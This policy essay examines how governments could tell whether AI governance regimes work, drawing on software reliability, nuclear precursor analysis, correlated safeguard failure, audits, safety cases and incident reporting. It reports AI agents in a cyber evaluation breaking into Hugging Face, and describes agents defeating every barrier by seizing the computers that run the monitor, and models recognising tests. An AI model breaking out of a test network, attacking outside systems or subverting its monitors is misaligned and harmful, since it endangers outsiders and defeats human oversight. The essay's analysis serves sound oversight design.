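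Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers fix them first, and the faults that remain cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

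Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered having several teams write separate versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. This works well if the versions fail independently, but experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates that critical systems require.

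In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much faster computers now let engineers simulate very extensive testing. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because even millions of test runs do not close the evaluation gap.

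Littlewood and Strigini also say that no single numerical limit applies to all software. A reactor's protection system may consist of a few lines of code, which engineers can analyse as well as run, while air traffic control involves a huge network of interacting systems. Combining testing with other evidence supports stronger claims, though these may still fall far short of what is needed. Evidence about AI could be improved in the same way, but a large general-purpose model is much closer in complexity to air traffic control than to the reactor's protection system.

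Self-driving cars are an easier case because road deaths are common enough to provide a known benchmark. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND, a research institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in its calculation. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

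*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) concluded that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale. Robotaxi companies have since built larger fleets, but the miles they drive with passengers provide evidence only after release.

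### Why each new model weakens the old record

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout the record. When a developer replaces its model, the new one may have faults and abilities that the old one lacked. An agent from 2023 probably couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, so the fact that it never did is hardly any evidence about the safeguards around its successors.

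Older years may still provide some evidence. Suppose a regulator counts the latest clean year in full, the year before it as half a year because the models have changed, the year before that as a quarter, and so on. Three clean years then amount to 1.75 years of evidence. Even an endless clean record would amount to no more than 2 years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so the upper limit on the yearly probability of a disaster could never fall below 78 per cent.

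Halving is an arbitrary choice, and evidence about parts that stay the same, such as a data centre's locks, should lose value more slowly.

### Learning from near misses

Regulators can sometimes learn from events that came close to disaster instead of waiting for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could form part of a chain leading to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. An expert committee had recommended such work in 1978.

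Reactor operators must report safety failures to the NRC. Analysts discard the minor ones and use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability that, given what had already gone wrong, the remaining protections would have failed too. For most events, the threshold for a precursor is a probability of one in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). If the probability reaches one in 1,000, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress.

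In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to cool it by other means. The NRC's analysts put the probability of core damage at 40 per cent, the highest on the NRC's list of significant precursors. No core damage occurred, so a count of disasters would not include the fire.

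The programme's early results show how much more information near misses can provide. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). With 100 reactors, that would mean about one every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth as high. Showing such a low rate from a clean record alone would take nearly 19,000 reactor-years, or almost 190 years with 100 reactors.

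The accuracy of the estimates depends on the models used to produce them, and the early models were crude. Sattison attributes the fall partly to more reliable systems and extra protections after Three Mile Island, but warns against inferring a long-term trend from the programme's reports. The NRC repeatedly changed how it selected and modelled events, so some apparent changes in risk may come from its methods.

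Precursors also differ greatly in importance. In 2024, the NRC identified ten, nine from the 165 reports it reviewed and one from an inspection. Over the ten years to 2024, it found 74, and two of them, less than 3 per cent of the count, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight remains effective, but that inference is too strong because the trend does not show what would have happened with less oversight.

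The nuclear programme had two advantages that AI regulators lack. The law already required detailed reports, and inspectors stationed at every plant could notice if an operator failed to file one. The NRC could use models of how reactor accidents develop. Nobody can yet calculate a figure like Browns Ferry's 40 per cent for the Hugging Face breach, because nobody has a tested model of the steps from such a breach to a catastrophe. Recording which safeguards failed and which held would be a first step towards building one.

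### When safeguards fail together

Near misses are useful because a disaster usually requires several failures at once. Suppose AI agents at a company try to attack outsiders ten times a year. Three barriers stand in the way: an isolated network, an automatic monitor and an employee who can stop the run. Each barrier fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail in one attempt out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). At ten attempts a year, that is 0.01 disasters a year, or one per century.

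Within a few years, the company could estimate how often each barrier fails. In five years it would see about 50 attempts and probably no disasters. If it checked every barrier on each attempt, it would see each barrier fail about five times.

Now suppose one attempt in 50 defeats all three barriers together, perhaps because the agent has gained control of the computers that run the monitor and alert the staff. In the other 49, the barriers fail independently as before. The rate becomes 10 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), or about 0.21 disasters a year.

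| | Barriers fail independently | One attempt in 50 defeats every barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each barrier | 10% | 11.8% |
| Disasters a year | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Average time between disasters | 100 years | About 5 years |
| Disasters a year with a fourth, similar barrier | 0.001 | 0.20 |

Disasters are 21 times as frequent, yet each barrier looks almost the same on its own. In 50 attempts, the company would expect each barrier to fail about six times instead of five, a difference it could not distinguish from luck. There is also a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of the 50 attempts would involve the shared cause. The company might then wrongly conclude that it had a century-long margin of safety. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk.

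Shared causes have defeated real safeguards many times. The Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin had three emergency pumps, two driven by electric motors and one by steam, so a single power failure should not have stopped them all. In 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers on all three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability of core damage at 3 per cent.

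AI safeguards probably share some causes of failure. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests and use a closely related model to monitor it, so wording that gets past one may get past the other. A model that recognises tests could make the results of several evaluations misleading at once. Safeguards that run on the same computers are vulnerable to the same intruder. Managers can also be a shared cause because they can switch safeguards off, as OpenAI did for its July cyber evaluation.

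AI safeguards also face deliberate opponents. Unlike resin beads that drift into a pump by accident, a criminal or a capable agent can keep trying until it finds a weakness that every barrier shares. Safeguards may therefore fail much less often in ordinary use than under attack.

Developers can make shared failures less likely by choosing different kinds of barriers. They could physically disconnect a test network, let another organisation hold the logs, and require a person to approve dangerous actions. An agent that took over the company's monitoring software would still be on a disconnected network. But as Butler and Finelli found with separately written programs, experiments cannot establish that failures are independent when they are extremely rare. A developer that multiplies three small failure rates needs some other reason to believe that its safeguards fail independently.

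## What would an AI governance regime have to show before it could be trusted?

A short record without disasters is weak evidence that a regime works, but a government can find out much sooner whether the parts of the regime work. It can check whether the rules cover the right models, whether officials learn about incidents, and whether a powerful company changes its conduct when officials order it to. Good results would be a reason to rely on the regime for now, although they would not prove that it works, because they would not establish that harm had fallen. If the results were bad, that would be a reason not to rely on it, even if nothing terrible had happened yet.

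### Seven tests

The table below sets out seven tests. The list is a synthesis, and no law or published standard contains all seven. The thresholds for failing each test are illustrative, so a legislature that used the list would have to set its own thresholds.

The coverage test draws on Kwon and Casper's work on internal AI systems, and the detection test draws on World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study of 24 countries. The verification and independence tests combine the Gujarat audit experiment with *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers. Enforcement has a separate test because inspectors detected North Korea's cheating but could not stop it from building a bomb. The revision test follows *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which treats SB 53 as a way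 to produce evidence for later, better policies. The cost test is modelled on the study of Californian workplace inspections, which measured jobs and sales as well as injuries.

| Test | What to measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the most capable models, including those used only inside companies, that the main safety duties reach | One of these models escapes the duties because of where its developer uses it or how much the developer earns |
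| Detection | Estimated share of incidents that those in charge learn of, and how soon | Less than half, or a serious break-in that they miss or that no reporting duty covers |
| Verification | Share of randomly chosen safety claims that an outsider can confirm without taking the developer's word | More than one claim in 20 is false, or no outsider routinely checks |
| Enforcement | Time from the finding of a breach by a leading developer to its correction | Officials know of the breach and cannot compel a correction within six months |
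| Revision | Time from the discovery of a gap in the rules to a rule that closes it | A similar incident a year later still falls outside the rules |
| Independence | How far findings depend on who pays the auditor, or on the company's political standing | Auditors report fewer faults at companies that pay them, or officials go easier on the government's allies |
| Acceptable cost | Money, staff time and delay for each measured improvement in safety | A cheaper rule would achieve the same improvement |

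Good results on some tests can't make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the rules cover 90 per cent of the relevant models, officials learn of 40 per cent of the breaches involving those models, auditors can confirm 80 per cent of these, and officials correct half of the confirmed ones. Officials would then correct only about 14 in every 100 breaches (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14). If they corrected every confirmed breach, the figure would rise to 29. If auditors also confirmed every breach that officials knew about, it would still reach only 36, because officials would not learn of most breaches.

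The cost test compares one rule with another because nobody can yet put a figure on the disasters that a rule prevents.

### How many incidents do officials miss?

A regulator can count the reports it receives but not the incidents that nobody reported. If outsiders compile a separate list, for example from news coverage, security researchers and victims, the regulator can compare it with its own to estimate how many incidents are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

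Suppose 12 incidents reach the regulator in a year, outsiders find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The regulator therefore knew about 4 of the outsiders' 10, or 40 per cent. If it also knew about 40 per cent of all the others, its 12 incidents are 40 per cent of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two lists together contain 18 different incidents (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 more happened that neither the regulator nor the outsiders know about.

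This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. That is often wrong. A spectacular break-in will probably reach both lists, while a quiet escape inside a company may reach neither. Suppose another 30 incidents went unreported and left no trace outside the companies. Both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60, so the regulator would be seeing 20 per cent of incidents while believing that it saw 40 per cent.

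The estimated total can also be too high. If outsiders stop recording an incident once the regulator has announced it, the lists overlap less. With 2 shared incidents instead of 4, the estimate would double to 60 even if only 30 had happened, and the regulator would look worse than it was. For AI, an underestimate seems more likely, because most incidents start inside a company. A regulator should therefore treat the 40 per cent as a probable upper limit.

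Small numbers make the estimate more uncertain. One more match would lower the estimated total to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. The regulator also needs dates and technical details to recognise when two records describe the same event.

A government can sometimes check directly by demanding a company's records. If California's complaint is right, the public had heard about at most about a third of the times OpenAI lost control of its AI in testing.

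### What an audit could find

An audit can involve a few weeks of testing or years of supervision, and people who rely on one need to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What it could find | What it would miss | When feasible |
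|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
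| 3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Little of importance, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

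Level 1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI in general, and level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would suspect the other of cheating.

In the case of the Hugging Face breach, a level 1 audit would probably have missed the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June, because the auditor would have been sending test queries to a model, not reading the company's alerts. A level 2 auditor would have seen records of earlier incidents and interviewed staff, and might have found the signs by talking to the right team. A level 3 auditor would have had continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to level 2, although Brundage and colleagues wrote before it began.

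Findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would end when the developer connected it.

The levels describe how much auditors see and how long they look. Nobody has yet measured how often an audit at each level gets the right answer. A regulator could do so by planting errors with a developer's help. If it hid 20 false statements in a set of safety records and the auditors found 12, their detection rate for that kind of error would be 60 per cent. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know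 the work well but also stand to gain if governments demand more of it.

Brundage and colleagues don't require auditors to be paid by someone other than the developer until level 3. At level 2 they would accept weaker protections, such as disclosed contract terms and limits on the share of an auditor's income from one client. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to require independent payment below level 3, since auditors whom factories chose and paid falsely reported many readings as legal.

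Independence is harder to protect in a field with so few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an official who hopes for a job at a laboratory may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for anyone moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

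California has started to build some of this. Random Lengths News reports that the newly signed SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and that AB 1405, also newly signed, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both laws faster.

Political pressure is also a concern. The FTC chairman who opened the commission's investigation into AI companies, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His dual role may help agencies coordinate, but it also brings the investigation closer to a president who has signed a voluntary accord with several of the leading companies.

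### Safety cases

An auditor needs something definite to check, and a safety case can provide it: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it.

Suppose a developer wants to test how well an unreleased model can attack computers. Its main claim is that the test will not harm outsiders. It might argue that agents cannot leave the test network, that a monitor would notice if they did, and that staff would then stop the run in time. Each step needs its own evidence, such as the results of specialists' attempts to escape from the network, or the time staff took to respond to practice alarms. A reviewer can then see which step is weakest. At OpenAI, it was probably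 the staff response. On 27 June, about a month after the first warning signs, staff traced an alert to the cyber evaluation and still let it continue.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term but little of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions at every stage to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one of those stages. Most AI safety cases, by contrast, focus on release and argue that the model is safe because tests have not found dangerous behaviour.

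They also find faults in how people construct the arguments. One published example supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack by citing test results, without explaining why those results would justify the claim. The main purpose of a safety case is to provide that explanation, because the same results could also mean that the testers had not tried hard enough. Without it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that people write to approve a decision they have already made.

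Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves doing exactly this, from the start of development until the system is retired.

The York criticism is strongest for models that a company uses only internally. A safety case written for release would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind them. But Feakins and colleagues rely on accepted practice in other industries and do not measure whether better safety cases lead to fewer accidents. A regulator could fairly easily collect some evidence for AI by paying a rival team to attack each step of a safety case's argument, then checking whether the developer changed the system in response. If the team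 found serious faults and the developer only reworded the document, the safety case would not have made the system safer.

### Emergency exercises

Even a good safety case can be wrong, so a regime also has to show what happens after a safeguard fails. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organisations would respond together. He attributes this to incentives, because a company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.

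His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers. Developers, cloud companies, power grid operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a developer and a cloud company each expecting the other to cut off the model. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met.

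This is only a proposal, and a filed plan proves little until somebody tries to carry it out. An unannounced drill would be more useful. Officials could tell a developer that one of its agents had stolen a hospital's passwords, then time how long the company took to find the run, stop it and reach someone at the hospital. They could compare the result with a real case, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach.

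SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they would respond to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The recommendations California published in November would add verified procedures for containing a model and shutting it down. A good drill of these procedures would include really shutting down at least a copy of the system, because people may discover only then that they lack the right password or that other services stop working too.

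### Reports from employees

Employees may know about problems that an auditor never thinks to ask about. Their knowledge matters especially in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, tips and its Attorney General's suspicions. The organization campaigns for stronger federal rules, but its description fits what has happened so far, since a watchdog group rather than a state inspector raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

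SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a state portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November she created a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI. The office was still hiring lawyers for it late that month (The Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026).

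Officials could test whether employee reporting channels work by looking back at the incidents they confirmed and counting how many an employee had reported first. If employees had known about 20 incidents and reported 2, the channel would be failing. The number of tips is a poor measure, because a rise could mean worse conduct or more trust in the channel. Officials should also check whether the people who reported problems still had their jobs a year later.

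SB 53's protection is limited to catastrophic risks, which may discourage early reports. An employee who saw agents reach the internet without doing any damage might not know whether the law protected a report about it. The protection also doesn't help with problems that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Readiness in 24 countries

In November the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a study of how well 24 countries have prepared to govern frontier AI. The researchers searched laws, government websites and other public sources for evidence on 130 points, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the points into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator, from S, the highest, to D. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

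| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risk and controlling deployment | 5 |

To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and public records since 2024 of officials receiving or handling specific AI incidents. Only a quarter of the countries did, although two-thirds had stable arrangements for standards. Countries seem to find it easier to write documents than to build a service that receives reports and acts on them.

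The gap may be larger than these figures show. A country can reach tier A, or even tier S, without requiring anyone to report near misses, which would be the most useful warnings. The study may also be too harsh on some countries, because World Internet Conference counts an arrangement as absent if the researchers found no public evidence of it, and some governments publish less than others. The countries are not a random sample, and France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU regulations.

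Readiness is also different from performance. Two countries that each have a reporting channel, a legal duty and public records of three incidents would both reach tier A, even if one had three incidents and the other had sixty. The completeness estimate would show this difference, which a search of laws and websites cannot. Similarly, the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both went on to have higher COVID-19 death rates than many other rich countries.

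### How four regimes score so far

The scorecard applies the seven tests to the public record of four regimes as of early December 2026. "Partial" means there is some favourable evidence but not enough to pass. "No evidence" means nobody has published a result to judge by.

| Test | EU AI Act | SB 53 | White House Accord | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partial: applies whatever the revenue, but its reach over models in testing is disputed | Partial: models used only internally face fewer duties | Partial: six American companies | Partial: each covers one company |
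| Detection | Partial: two companies told officials before the public, but the share of incidents reported is unknown | Fail: the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, according to the state | No evidence | Fail: Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did |
| Verification | No evidence: questions sent, no published checks | Fail: no routine outside check | No evidence: auditors not yet due | Partial: METR can examine Anthropic |
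| Enforcement | No evidence: no fine or order yet | No evidence: the state sued under other laws | Fail: no means of compulsion | Fail: outsiders cannot compel a company unless a law does |
| Revision | Partial: amended in eight months, but the compute threshold is unchanged | No evidence: changes proposed, none enacted | No evidence | Partial: quick to change, sometimes to weaker promises |
| Independence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
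| Acceptable cost | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

No regime passes any of the tests, and 15 of the 28 results are "no evidence". The rows for independence and cost are empty because nobody has made the comparisons they require. For example, no one has published a comparison of what AI auditors find when the developer pays them with what they find when someone else does.

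SB 53 has more failures than the EU's AI Act partly because the July breach tested it. The European Commission did not have its enforcement powers until August, and its position might look worse once a company refuses to cooperate. SB 53 is also less ambitious. Singer and colleagues describe it as a "trust but verify" law that lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and empowers the state to check it. By that standard, the missing checks are a serious weakness. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

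The Accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and it fails on enforcement by design. It could still do well on verification if the companies hired good auditors and published the findings.

### Tests with dates

Several of the empty cells could start to fill within weeks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that had signed the Accord agreed on dates for its main steps at a meeting on 3 December. The other dates come from state laws and a presidential announcement in October.

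| Date | Event | Which test it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor, and to announce how they will introduce controls | Verification, independence |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, with incident reports due within 72 hours; deadline for large developers to register | Coverage, detection |
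| From January 2027 | California publishes its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents | Detection |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies to have minimum standards for internal controls, and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees | Verification |
| About 1 February 2027 | Federal task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due 120 days after its creation | Revision |
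| From 2028 | Independent audits in Illinois | Verification, independence |

California's first summary may contain few critical safety incidents or none, because SB 53 defines them so narrowly. An empty summary would not mean that 2026 was a safe year, since agents from several companies broke into outside systems. The state will combine the reports and remove identifying details, so outsiders will not be able to match them against their own lists of incidents. California could do the matching itself and publish an estimate of how many incidents it had missed.

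New York uses the same narrow definition, but registration there may give a clearer result. Officials could check whether any developers are missing from the register by comparing it with other evidence of who is training very large models, such as chip purchases. Under the state's current guidance, large developers will have to submit summaries of their internal risks every quarter, according to National Law Review. If a company's summary never changed while its models improved, officials would have reason to ask questions.

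Illinois will take longer, because its law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start a year later. They will be the first audits that an American state has required of frontier developers. If Illinois had a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks, as Gujarat did, it could learn from the first year's audits how far to trust them.

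## Should governments act before any regime is proven?

Developers will keep releasing new models while the evidence about AI governance remains incomplete, so governments have to choose a policy before they know what works. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench a useless or even harmful rule, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. An earlier edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, adds that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce a risk.

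Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. They find much better evidence for some risks than for others. The evidence of harm from AI-generated media is robust, for example, but for risks that depend on future abilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Those break-ins show that a developer can lose control of its agents for days, but not that people could lose control permanently, because Hugging Face's staff stopped the agents.

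When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. American drug law puts it on the manufacturer, so a medicine without good evidence stays off the market. An American AI developer can generally release a model unless someone shows that doing so would break a law, so missing evidence favours the developer. Nobody has proven that new AI rules work, as their critics correctly point out, or that companies can manage the risks without them.

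### When is an unproven rule worth its cost?

An invented example shows how much proof a government should want. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in the coming year of an AI disaster that would do 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 50 units (0.05 × 1,000). A rule that halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected damage by 25 units, so it is worth adopting if it costs 20 units. But if there is only a 50 per cent chance that the rule works at all, its expected benefit falls to 12.5 units, and the government would lose 7.5 units on average by adopting it.

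In general, a rule pays when:

q × r × p × H > C

Here q is the chance that the rule works, r is the share of the risk it removes if it works, p is the chance of the disaster, H is the damage, and C is the cost of the rule. Only H varies in the table.

| Damage from the disaster | Benefit if the rule certainly works | Benefit at an even chance | Net result at an even chance | Lowest chance of working at which the rule pays |
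|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 6.25 | −13.75 | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 25 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 125 | +105 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | +1,230 | 0.8% |

A government should therefore demand much less proof that a rule works when the possible damage is very large. If the possible damage is 1,000 units, the government needs to be 80 per cent confident that the rule works, but if it is 10,000 units, 8 per cent is enough.

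This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a big enough imagined disaster could justify almost any rule. Larger disasters may be less likely. If a disaster ten times as bad is a tenth as probable, the expected damage is still 50 and the unproven rule still isn't worth adopting. A rule can also backfire, for instance by moving development to less careful companies. If a rule is equally likely to raise the chance of disaster from 5 to 7.5 per cent or lower it to 2.5 per cent, its expected benefit is zero, however large the disaster.

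A reporting rule that costs only 2 is much easier to justify. If there is an even chance that reports would reduce the risk by a tenth, their expected benefit is 2.5 (50 × 0.1 × 0.5).

Reports can also justify their cost through what officials learn from them. Suppose a year of reports would reveal whether the more expensive rule addresses the causes of incidents. The government would then adopt that rule only if it worked. The rule has an even chance of working and would gain 5 a year if it did, so the information is worth 2.5 for each year in which the government acts on it. If the reports had only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, the information would be worth 0.5 a year, and the reports would take four years to repay their cost. The information would be worth nothing if nobody read the reports or if the law's definitions excluded the important incidents.

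### Permanent damage and permanent laws

The example assumes that society recovers from the disaster. If society instead lost 1,000 units every year for 30 years, the total damage would be 30,000, without discounting later years. The rule with an even chance of working would then have an expected benefit of 375, nearly 19 times its cost.

Waiting is also more dangerous when the damage could be permanent, because the government cannot correct its mistake. After an ordinary cyberattack, a hospital can restore its records and officials can change the rules, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help people make a biological weapon.

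Laws can be hard to reverse too. If the disaster is again set at 1,000 units and the government would keep a working rule for ten years, that rule would gain 50 units over that time. A useless rule would lose 20 units a year until the government repealed it.

| Time until a useless rule is repealed | Loss if the rule is useless | Average result at an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | +15 |
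| 2.5 years | 50 | 0 |
| 10 years | 200 | −75 |

So an unproven rule that is a bad bet for a single year can be a good one over ten, provided the government would discover a failure and repeal the rule within two and a half years. That condition is hard to meet. The Gujarat audit experiment took about that long to produce results, and it measured factory pollution, which is much easier to observe than a rare disaster.

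Legislatures can sometimes replace a law quickly. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and two years later it replaced it with a lighter one based on notices to the public. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. A law that legislators can easily repeal is also easier for opponents to weaken, whether or not it works.

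An expiry date limits the harm a mistaken law can do. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. If that turns out to be a mistake, a three-year ban is better than a permanent one, but states would produce less evidence about their own rules in the meantime. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the same two legislators argued that the federal framework had to be durable enough to survive changes in Congress. Durability helps companies plan, but it also keeps a mistaken rule in place longer. Waiting carries a similar risk because, as Collingridge warned, a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it.

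### The case against binding rules

The main sides in this debate differ partly in the values they would give these numbers. President Trump's administration emphasises the downsides of rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump considers the AI industry critical for global competition and the American stock market, and that he has encouraged companies to police themselves.

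The best argument for waiting to regulate is that delaying AI can also harm people. If a rule delays a system that would have helped researchers find a new medicine, some patients will die without anyone connecting their deaths to the rule. Legislators may also write requirements for today's models that make no sense for the next generation, and a company that operates nationally may have to follow different requirements in each state.

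The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate is not independent and rests on assumptions the group chose. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a safety law for a few frontier developers.

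The administration has opposed light rules as well as burdensome ones. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. A committee of Utah's Republican-led House approved it without dissent. But in February the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The harm to innovation is a weak objection to a rule this light, which would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a little harm. The objection to 50 different state rules is stronger, but a single federal reporting law would resolve it.

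### Starting with rules that produce evidence

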